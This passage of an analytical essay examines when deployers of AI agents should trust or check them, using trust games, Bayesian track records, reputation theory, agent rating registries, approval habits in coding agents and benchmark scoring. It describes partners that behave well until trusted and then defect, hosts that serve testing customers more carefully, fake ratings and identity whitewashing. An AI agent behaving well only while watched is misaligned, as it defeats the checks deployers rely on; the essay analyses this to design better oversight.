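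This point may also explain the collapse at higher costs. Raising the cost of a check from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of safe developers at the balance point from 49% to 20%. Adoption without checking loses money once that share falls below 17%, so at the higher cost even a modest downswing in the cycle would make adopters who never check better off leaving the market.

The third analysis uses reinforcement learning, in which players learn from their own results instead of copying others. Each player estimates what every strategy earns and moves the estimate 5% of the way towards each new result. Players choose a strategy at random 1% of the time and otherwise choose the one with the highest estimate. At a checking cost of 1, enough trusters remained to keep developers from turning unsafe, whereas the replicator simulation had collapsed at that cost. At a cost of 2, trusters and constant checkers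 died out quickly and developers became unsafe.

Developers were more likely to stay safe when players chose strategies at random more often. When players did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2, although most users never checked. Three of the five user strategies involve checks, so about 6% of users would have been trying one at any moment even if all preferred not to. When players instead learned four times as fast, every developer was unsafe at a cost of 1.5. A deployer could deliberately check a fixed share of its work at random rather than rely on accidental exploration.

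### Partners who wait until nobody is looking

The idea that trust means fewer checks came from a simpler game. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their 50-round version, trusters checked every round until cooperative moves outnumbered defections by three, then checked 25% of the time.

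Their game also contained a strategy that *Trust or Check?* leaves out, in which a betrayer cooperates until its partner starts to trust it and then defects. The betrayer gets away with about four rounds of defection on average if the truster checks 25% of the time, and about 21 if the truster checks 4% of the time. Each of these rounds earns the betrayer 2 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation, but after it is discovered it gets neither. Betrayal therefore earns more than continued cooperation when the truster checks less often than about once in 29 rounds.

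Han and colleagues found that, unless checks were free, trusters were most common when they checked at an intermediate rate. Checking more often than that wasted money, while checking too rarely let betrayers profit. When checks were cheap but trusters rarely used them, the presence of trust-based strategies lowered overall cooperation. In shorter games of 20 rounds, raising all payoffs a thousandfold made betrayers by far the most common players, because a single successful betrayal was worth so much.

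*Trust or Check?* does not model betrayers, developers that start out safe and later become unsafe, so trusters save on checking without taking on more risk. An unsafe developer in the model is unsafe from the first round and never passes the three initial checks, so the later checks, made at a 25% rate, have no one left to catch. A real developer may pass a customer's first tests and then lower quality through a silent update.

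Adding such a developer to the earlier example makes safety harder to sustain. Suppose it supplies safe systems for three rounds and unsafe ones for the remaining seven. From a truster, it earns 3 in each of the three safe rounds and 3.5 in each of an average of 3.47 unsafe rounds before discovery. That totals about 21, compared with 30 for a developer that stays safe. From a never-checker, it earns 33.5. If all checking users are trusters, switching becomes more profitable than staying safe when never-checkers exceed 72% of users, instead of 84%. If trusters cut their later checking rate from 25% to 5%, switching earns slightly more than 30 even when there are no never-checkers.

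### Accidental errors

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* also models accidental errors, in which even a good partner does the opposite of what it intended. When both players always check, one accidental defection provokes retaliation and cooperation breaks down. At an error rate of 2.5% per move, there is a 92% chance that at least one of two players errs within 50 rounds. A truster misses any error in a round it doesn't check, so cooperation can continue.

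In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies raised cooperation most when players made errors about 2% to 3% of the time. The paper also examined two games with less severe conflicts. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, but risky if it doesn't. In a snowdrift game, each player would prefer the other to do the work but would do it alone if necessary. Trust-based strategies also raised cooperation in stag hunts when players made errors, but did little without errors, because players who always cooperated became established and didn't need to check.

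When trusters cut their checks from 25% to 4% after trust was established, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma but rose in the other two games. A developer resembles a player in the prisoner's dilemma if it can profit from unsafe systems and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. The case for very rare checks is therefore weakest where developers gain most from neglecting safety.

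In the two earlier papers, a truster who discovers a defection never trusts that partner again, whereas in *Trust or Check?* the truster can trust the partner again after another run of good results. This rule would help a developer that has repaired a fault, but it could also help one that alternates between good and bad periods. The game includes no developers that alternate in this way, so its simulations can't show how much harm the rule would do.

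### Who triggers the penalty

The conclusion of *Trust or Check?* describes the penalty as something developers may face when someone detects unsafe behaviour. But in the model's payoffs, a developer incurs the penalty in every round in which a user adopts its unsafe system, even if that user never checks. The model therefore assumes that somebody outside the game detects every case.

If this outsider catches only a quarter of cases, the penalty has to be four times as large to have the same average effect. And if developers pay only after a user's check, the formula changes to

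(b − c) − xb − (1 − x)(b − v)/r.

With the earlier values, supplying safe systems stops benefiting the developer once more than 73% of users never check. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 10 lifts this threshold only to 78%. If nobody checks, the developer loses c by supplying safe systems, however large the penalty is. A penalty can therefore replace users' checks only if someone else investigates. *Trust AI regulation*, which uses a one-shot model of users, developers and regulators, adds that regulators also need incentives to regulate effectively.

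The game also gives every user equal weight, which understates the influence of large customers. If payoffs grow with the amount of business, x should measure never-checkers' share of revenue, not their share of users. In the original example, one retailer that brings in 20% of the developer's revenue and checks its refunds could then be enough to keep the developer safe. Hundreds of small shops that check may have little effect if the biggest customers never check.

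### When quality is a noisy rate

Reliability differs from safety in the model because good agents also fail. A check of one refund can't show whether the developer tested its agent carefully. Suppose a round is now a single refund, users who check leave after the first mistake, and the values of b, c and v stay the same. The difference between careful and careless developers then shrinks:

| Failure rate of careful and careless agents | Average rounds out of ten that a constant checker stays | Never-checkers above which care stops paying |
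|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100%, as in the original game | 10 and 1 | 84% |
| 2% and 10% | 9.1 and 6.5 | 48% |
| 2% and 4% | 9.1 and 8.4 | Care doesn't pay even if everyone checks |

If a careful developer's agent fails on 2% of refunds and a careless developer's on 4%, the careless developer loses so few extra customers over ten refunds that its savings outweigh the loss. Checking more refunds makes the two agents easier to tell apart, but 87% of users would see even the careful agent fail at least once in 100 checked refunds, so users who leave after one mistake would abandon most good agents. Users need to compare failure rates over many refunds instead, and gathering that evidence costs more than one check per round.

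The checks also have to reveal whether the agent was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people relied more on better AI advisers only when they were shown the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A clerk who reads the refund agent's explanations but never compares them with the payment records might therefore spend a lot of time checking without putting any pressure on the developer.

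Checking erodes even when safety is a matter of degree. As failures become rarer, each check finds fewer of them, and each user has more reason to leave checking to others. The penalty result also holds if the expected penalty for the additional failures exceeds the savings from carelessness. If carelessness raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the fine for each failure would have to be at least 50 times the saving per refund, assuming someone detects every failure.

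The three clear-cut outcomes are less likely to hold because developers can choose among many levels of care. A decline in checking may therefore lead to a gradual loss of quality instead of a sudden switch to unsafe systems. Users would find a gradual decline harder to notice, and many would keep using an agent that is slightly worse but still profitable.

One user's checks also protect others less when deployments differ. In the game, an unsafe developer gives everyone the same unsafe system, but a host might recognise customers that run tests and serve them more carefully, leaving the others with the cheaper configuration. In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) note that extensive inquiries about a person's past may make that person more or less willing to reciprocate. A host may likewise treat customers differently because they run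 checks, so their results may not reflect the service that others receive.

A fault can be confined to one customer's deployment or one host, even when a host treats all its customers alike. If the airline discovers that its rewritten harness misreads a fare rule, fixing it doesn't help the hotel chain. If the retailer finds a fault in the model's weights, the hotel chain may benefit once the developer publishes a repaired version and host B installs it. But the retailer's checks on host A can't detect a faulty template on host B's servers, so the hotel chain still has to check for itself or find another customer of host B that does.

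## How far a track record should count

The hotel chain can't check everything host B does, but it has months of its own results, and another customer of host B may share more. A good record can justify fewer checks if it is long enough, recent enough and about the same system. A track record can also give the host a reason to avoid mistakes, if a bad one drives customers away.

### What fifty clean refunds show

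Suppose a clerk checks the first 50 refunds from the retailer's agent and finds them all correct. To turn this into a probability, the retailer needs a prior, which is a belief about the agent before seeing the evidence. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the expected success rate is then (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which here is 51/52, or about 98%.

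The probability that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of refunds is much lower, at 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40%. Raising it to 95% takes 298 clean refunds, almost the same number as the zero-failure formula gives. One wrong refund among the 50 would lower the expected success rate only to 96%, but would cut the probability of a failure rate below 1% from 40% to 9%.

The uniform prior underrates an agent that has already passed the developer's tests. The retailer could count 200 clean test refunds at half weight, as if they were 100 real ones. After 50 clean refunds in use, the probability that the agent's failure rate is below 1% would then be 78%. The retailer has to judge what weight to use, based on how closely the tests resemble its own orders.

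### Letting old evidence fade

These calculations assume that the agent stays the same. If it may have changed without notice, older results should count less. One simple method multiplies the weight of past results by 0.9 each week. If the retailer checks 50 refunds a week and all are correct, the record grows towards 50 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 refunds. Even after years, the record can't exceed this limit, which equals ten weeks' worth of checks.

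With 500 clean refunds, the retailer can rule out failure rates above about 0.6%, but it can never rule out lower ones. A small shop that checks five refunds a week would never have the equivalent of more than 50 clean refunds, so it could never be more than 40% sure that the failure rate is below 1%.

How quickly old results should fade depends on how often the system changes. If changes come at random, keeping 90% of old results' weight each week suits a system that changes five or six times a year. Chauvin and colleagues detected roughly one to two and a half changes per endpoint per year, which would justify keeping 95% to 98%. Their figures cover only the served model, but the airline's harness and fare rules also change.

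Failures also count for less over time. A wrong refund loses half its weight in under seven weeks, so a developer could wait for a bad record to disappear. Reducing the weight is reasonable if the developer has repaired the fault. If nobody knows what caused the failure, the retailer can keep it at full weight until someone finds the cause.

### When to start the record again

Fading allows for changes that nobody announces. When the retailer knows about a change, it can decide how much of the old record still applies. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should combine its operator, service endpoint, model or software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour, among other things. A new version would then be a new identity. For the refund agent, a reasonable policy might be:

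| Change | What to do with the old record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | Start again, or carry over a small share | New weights may fail on different refunds |
| New host, same snapshot | Start again | The Kimi template fault broke tool calls even with the right weights |
| Rewritten harness or new tools | Start again | The harness can change which tasks the agent solves |
| Small edit to the system prompt | Keep most of it and rerun the regression tests | Even a limit on reply length lowered one of Anthropic's coding scores |
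| New kind of refund | Keep it for the old kinds only | One-card refunds reveal little about two-card refunds |

Carrying over a small share of a track record doesn't save much work. A tenth of a 500-refund record counts as 50 refunds, so the retailer would need another 248 without a failure to be 95% sure again that the failure rate is below 1%.

Strict resets may also lead a developer with a perfect record to delay a useful repair to avoid losing that record. The retailer can reduce this problem by keeping a separate record of the developer's updates. If the last ten updates caused no trouble, the uniform prior gives an 11/12 chance, or 92%, that the next one won't either. This record carries over to a new snapshot because it describes how carefully the developer releases software.

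### When the fear of losing customers is enough

Suppose host B earns a margin of m each month from the hotel chain and could save s by cutting corners for one month. The chain would notice with probability q and leave for good. Money earned next month is worth δ times as much to the host as money earned now, where δ is less than 1 because of interest and because the contract might end anyway. All future margins together are worth δm + δ²m + … = δm/(1 − δ), so cutting corners doesn't pay as long as

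s ≤ qδm/(1 − δ).

With m = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9 if q is 0.1 and 4.5 if q is 0.5. Suppose the host earns $1,000 a month from the chain and would save $2,000 by lowering precision. The risk of losing the chain deters it from doing so if the chance of detection is 50%, but not if it is 10%. The limit is the same for a host that plans to cut corners every month until the chain notices.

The limit is lower if the chain sometimes leaves a careful host by mistake. If f is the monthly chance of such a mistake, the condition becomes s ≤ δ(q − f)m/(1 − δ(1 − f)). With q at 0.5, raising f from 0 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 4.5 to about 1.9. The chain therefore gains little from a test that catches more careless hosts if it also raises many more false alarms.

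*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) derives a condition of this kind for markets where customers always find out about poor quality and tell each other. At an interest rate of 5%, the limit on the saving from cheating is 20 times the margin. But if competition pushes prices down to costs, the margin is zero and even a tiny saving makes cheating profitable. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality. To get higher quality, they have to pay a price far enough above the costs that the seller could recover by leaving the business.

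Carl Shapiro's 1983 paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* explains why competition doesn't eliminate this premium. New sellers first have to supply good quality at a loss until customers recognise it, and the later premium repays that investment.

This theory suggests that reputation may work better on developers than on hosts. A developer can't recover what it spent on training by leaving the business, so even a competitive price may be well above its recoverable costs. A host that rents its hardware could stop paying for it at any time, so if it also charges close to its costs, it has little to lose when a customer leaves. A host with an expensive data centre or a well-known brand would have more to lose.

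Klein and Leffler also assume that customers know which company served them and that a disgraced firm can't return under a new name. Neither assumption is certain to hold for AI agents. Kimi's users blamed the model for faults that hosts had introduced, so the hosts responsible didn't suffer the full damage to their reputation.

### Why good reputations wear out

Even a reputation that keeps a company careful for years may not last. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived firm that serves a series of customers, each of whom sees noisy results from earlier sales. Customers don't know whether the firm is committed (it always takes care) or ordinary (it maximises its profits). Fudenberg and Levine had already shown that a patient ordinary firm can do almost as well as a firm known to be committed. Cripps and colleagues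 proved that this advantage is temporary, because customers eventually learn that the firm is ordinary.

The better a developer's reputation, the less each new result affects it. Suppose careful developers' agents get 2% of refunds wrong and careless developers' agents get 4% wrong. A customer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful will lower that to 33% after one wrong refund. A customer who starts at 99% will only drop to 98%. A developer with an excellent reputation loses almost nothing from one lapse, so it has little reason to avoid the next one. Over time the lapses add up, and customers can tell that the developer isn't committed to being careful.

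A reputation can last if customers observe care directly, because one careless act then reveals that the firm isn't reliably careful. It can also last if taking care is profitable within each sale, for example because the penalty for carelessness exceeds the saving. The theorem doesn't show how long a reputation takes to fade otherwise. If developers replace their models every few months, customers may never collect enough results to tell whether a developer is careful.

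Cripps and colleagues suggest that realistic models of long-run reputation need something to keep renewing customers' uncertainty, such as a chance that the firm's type changes. A new owner or a shortage of computing power could change a developer's type. Discounting old evidence has a similar effect. With a record capped at 500 clean refunds, one wrong refund doubles the estimated failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. If the retailer instead gave full weight to ten years of clean checks, the estimate would stay below 0.01% after one wrong refund, and the developer would have little to fear from it.

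### An experiment on trust between agents

Chen tested how language models use a partner's record in a survival game. Four agents have to find a four-part password to escape a room. Each can solve one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part of the password. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score nothing.

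Three agents ran the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave wrong answers. The other agents could only infer its mistakes from conflicting endorsements or a failed password. For the baseline, each model played without any memory of earlier games. Chen counted it as trust if a model that did remember a reliable partner checked less than this baseline. The average number of checks per game was:

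| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the partner was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4 mini is unclear, because the paper's main table marks its drop as statistically significant but the appendix describes it as not significant.

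Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. With a reliable partner, the models that formed trust cut their checks within a few games. After an early failure, most models were still checking more than that when the eleven games ended. The size of this effect varied a lot between models. After the failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did without memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged the same number of checks with or without the failure.

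The models also differed in which partners they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7% in the baseline. The two Claude models spread their checks across the whole team much as before, so one agent's mistake also reduced their trust in its blameless teammates somewhat.

Two failures in a row drew more suspicion than two further apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after failures in games 1 and 2, compared with 24% after failures in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53% and 37%. But the total number of checks hardly differed. When the two consecutive failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, though this average includes the three games before the failures. Timing therefore had a clearer effect on whom these models checked than on how much they checked. Ignoring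 clustering is a weakness of the refund record described above, because several failures in one week may point to a bad update.

Constant checking did badly in this game. In the runs with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Under all six schedules of partner behaviour, it scored lowest and GPT-5.1 scored highest. But the game penalises every round of delay, whereas a retailer can usually hold a refund for a few hours with little harm. Flash may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to checking.

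The experiment was small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each failure schedule. It used simple arithmetic, a scripted partner and a single payoff structure. It is good evidence that models differ in how they respond to a partner's track record, but it can't show which response would suit a refund agent.

### Registries and ratings for agents

The agents in Chen's game always knew which partner they were dealing with, but a buyer on an open market first has to establish who a seller is. ERC-8004, a proposed standard, went live in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. It provides a public registry of agents and another for the ratings they receive. It also has a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes that registry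 as not yet meaningfully populated.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
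| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, because a platform might fund accounts for many genuine users. The more serious problem is that almost every rating lacks supporting evidence, regardless of who submitted it.

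A simple average of these ratings is also easy to manipulate. To move an average from m to a target τ after n ratings, an attacker needs one rating of (n + 1)τ − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack. Even then, the median agent on each blockchain could reach an average of 90 with one more rating of 100. The median rating would be harder to manipulate than the average, because an attacker would need to control about half of the ratings.

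In fairness, the standard warns against averaging unfiltered ratings and is meant as a base for others to build better scoring systems. The stakes have also been small so far. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it. More money might attract more careful reviewers, but it would also attract more determined fraud.

A seller with a bad record can also start again under a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this whitewashing and notes that when new identities are easy to get, everyone has to distrust newcomers until they have "paid their dues". Suppose host B could return under a new name and regain its margin after three months. Getting caught would then cost it δ(1 + δ + δ²)m instead of all its future margins. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the largest saving that reputation can offset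 falls from 4.5 to 1.2. A longer probation would raise that limit but also make entry more expensive for honest newcomers.

Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can replace the file that describes the service. A buyer could therefore buy a well-rated identity and use it for a different agent.

Some sellers may build a good record only to exploit it later, as the betrayers in Han and colleagues' game did. A seller could handle thousands of $5 refunds correctly to win a contract for $5,000 refunds. Buyers can guard against this by keeping separate records for different tasks and amounts. ERC-8004 lets reviewers label their ratings, but it doesn't define what the labels or numbers mean. On Base, for example, 730 of the 764 scores above 100 were revenue figures.

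*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified owner, so that others can disregard praise from the owner's other agents. The hotel chain already has a contract with a known company, so fake identities are less of a concern. But host B could still retire a product name with a bad record, so the chain should keep records on both the company and the product.

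Payments are harder to fake than reviews because they cost money. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days. Its methods rate a seller through chains of payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulations with 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that relies on similarity between buyers. The researchers work for Circle, which issues a digital currency used for such payments, so it would benefit from their wider use. A payment shows only that someone bought the service, not that it was good.

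A buyer can reduce the damage from a misleading score by capping what the agent can spend. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a global reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer risks. A retailer that caps each refund by a well-rated agent at $100 can lose much less to a single mistake than one that sets no cap.

### More freedom for a good record

A deployer can reward a good record by letting the agent do more without approval. Data from coding agents suggest that users grant more freedom over time. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

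Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the agent's record may not be the only cause. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change the setting. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, which would leave a higher share of satisfied users in the experienced group.

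More recent evidence suggests that habit plays a large part. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A run of harmless requests is a kind of record, but it is far too short to justify approving almost anything.

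The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to support a new default in which software screens the agent's actions. That software blocked 89% of the same commands. The change began on August 14, 2026, so greater freedom in Claude Code after that date may reflect the default setting as much as users' trust.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The freedom developers gave agents varied more between developers than between activities. If that freedom depended mainly on how well agents perform, one might expect larger differences between activities, though developers also use different agents.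 When asked what would make them grant more freedom, the developers wanted reliability, but more than half of their answers also called for limits, visibility or a way to undo actions. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a user's past approvals, rejections and corrections when to ask for permission. This could reduce pointless interruptions. But if users approve requests without reading them, the agent would count those approvals as evidence that it needs less supervision.

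The retailer can avoid this problem by counting only refunds that a clerk has compared with the payment records. Suppose, as before, that a check costs $5 and catches 90% of mistakes, and that a wrong refund loses the full amount. If p is the failure rate, a check pays for itself only on refunds above 5/(0.9p) dollars. Setting p to its 95% upper limit under the uniform prior gives a cautious spending limit:

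| Clean refunds on record | Upper limit on failure rate | Largest refund paid without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7% | $97 |
| 150 | 2.0% | $283 |
| 298 | 1.0% | $557 |
| 500 | 0.6% | $932 |

These limits are sound only if the agent is no more likely to get a large refund wrong than a small one, so the record should include some large refunds. The retailer also has to keep checking a random sample of the refunds the agent pays by itself. If it stopped, a record that counts as 500 refunds would count as only about 174 after ten weeks, and the spending limit would fall from $932 to $328. Checking 50 refunds a week to maintain the higher limit would cost $250.

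## Rewarding reliability through scores, training and contracts

A higher spending limit rewards an agent only after a deployer has paid to build up its record. Other rewards take effect earlier. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, training makes a model do more of whatever is rewarded, and a contract sets what a host earns for good and bad work. If the scores, training rewards and contracts don't account for wrong answers and failures on repeated tasks, developers and hosts have less reason to prevent them.

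### Scores that reward guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is unsure should always guess, because guessing can't lower its score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth could give partial credit for admitting doubt, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained falsehoods. The paper argues that such grading helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently.

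Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give nothing for "I don't know", and tell the model the rule. Here t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

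The refund agent declines by passing the request to a clerk. In the earlier example, a clerk's check is worth its cost once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 2.8%, so the agent should act alone only when it is at least 97.2% sure. The matching penalty is 35 points per error, so a benchmark that deducts only one point would still encourage far too many guesses for this job.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring rule affects whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, compares the two answers and declines if they disagree. Average scores on 4,326 factual questions were:

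| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score without safeguard, errors cost 1 point | Score with safeguard, errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if it judged by accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if it used the penalty and stated it in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

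Newer models than these may be less overconfident. The researchers also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that sensibly declines to answer when a test states the penalty for wrong answers may still guess in ordinary use. Deployers can partly address this by putting the threshold in the system prompt, if the model follows it.

### What leaderboards count now

Some current rankings penalise errors. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' widely cited index, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. The test's own headline score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that penalising wrong guesses makes the score better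 reflect how useful a model is in practice.

The overall index handles AA-Omniscience differently, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. The Decoder explains that the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions and declined the other 6% or so.

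In version 4 of the index, according to VentureBeat, accuracy and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. The new weights make guessing more attractive. For a model that gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, one more guess could never have raised its index score under the old weights, but now it does if the chance of being right is above two thirds.

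Two other parts of the index give no credit for work with serious errors. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks across several business programs, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule. FrontierCode 2.0 gives no credit for a code change that fails any essential check. An airline might similarly give an agent no credit for a refund issued without an identity check, even if the amount was right.

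Agents get no credit for repeatability in the index. Five of the nine evaluations run each task three or five times, but Artificial Analysis averages the results, so the erratic and the predictable refund agents described earlier would get the same score. Artificial Analysis does report pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a separate test of 80 data-analysis tasks that doesn't count towards the index.

Hallucination rates have fallen a lot in the best cases. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. The questions have changed since then, and nothing shows that the benchmark caused the improvement. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without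 the model's accuracy.

### A reward for succeeding every time

Developers can also train models for repeatability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) explains that standard methods maximise the average reward, which is the success rate p when each attempt is marked either right or wrong.

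Another approach, described in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), uses a reward that matches pass@k, which gives 1 point if at least one of k attempts is correct. The refund agent instead needs a reward that matches pass^k, which gives 1 point only if all k attempts succeed. The expected reward is then pᵏ.

These rewards direct training towards different tasks. The table shows how strongly each one favours a small improvement in p, calculated as the slope of the expected reward:

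| Current success rate on a task | Average success | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.28 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0005 | 3.28 |

Rewarding the best of five therefore concentrates training on tasks the agent rarely solves. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this can lower the success rate on a single attempt, because changes that help with those tasks may make the model worse at others. An all-five reward concentrates training on tasks the agent nearly always solves, and might leave it bad at two-card refunds. *POPE* (2026) describes the underlying conflict between improving on problems a model can already solve and learning to solve new ones. A developer could reduce the risk by training on average success first and switching to the all-five reward later.

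Giving every attempt in a group the same reward can also reinforce a bad answer because a good one happened to be in its group, which *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking." Conversely, if the reward requires all five attempts to succeed, one failure leaves the good attempts unrewarded. At a success rate of 80%, about 67% of groups of five would get no reward. Scoring attempts individually avoids this. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, each successful attempt belongs to 126 possible groups of five, and all five attempts succeed in 35 of them. Its reward could then be 35/126, or about 0.28, while failed attempts would get zero.

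### What training experiments have found

Researchers have increasingly trained models to maximize the score of their best attempt out of several, partly to keep their answers diverse (*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, 2026). The evidence on training agents to succeed on every attempt is therefore mostly indirect.

*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) tested a model that plans physical tasks, running each task ten times. The model's average success rate was 85.4%, but it passed only 61% of tasks on all ten runs. It failed 3% on every run and passed the other 36% on some runs, which suggests there is room for improvement. If further training made the model dependable on that 36%, it could pass 97% of tasks every time. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warns that success across repeated attempts neither predicts nor limits what a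 model can achieve after training.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's failed attempts at a task, step by step, with the agent's own longest successful attempt at it. This requires no outside example, but it can't help with a task the agent never solves.

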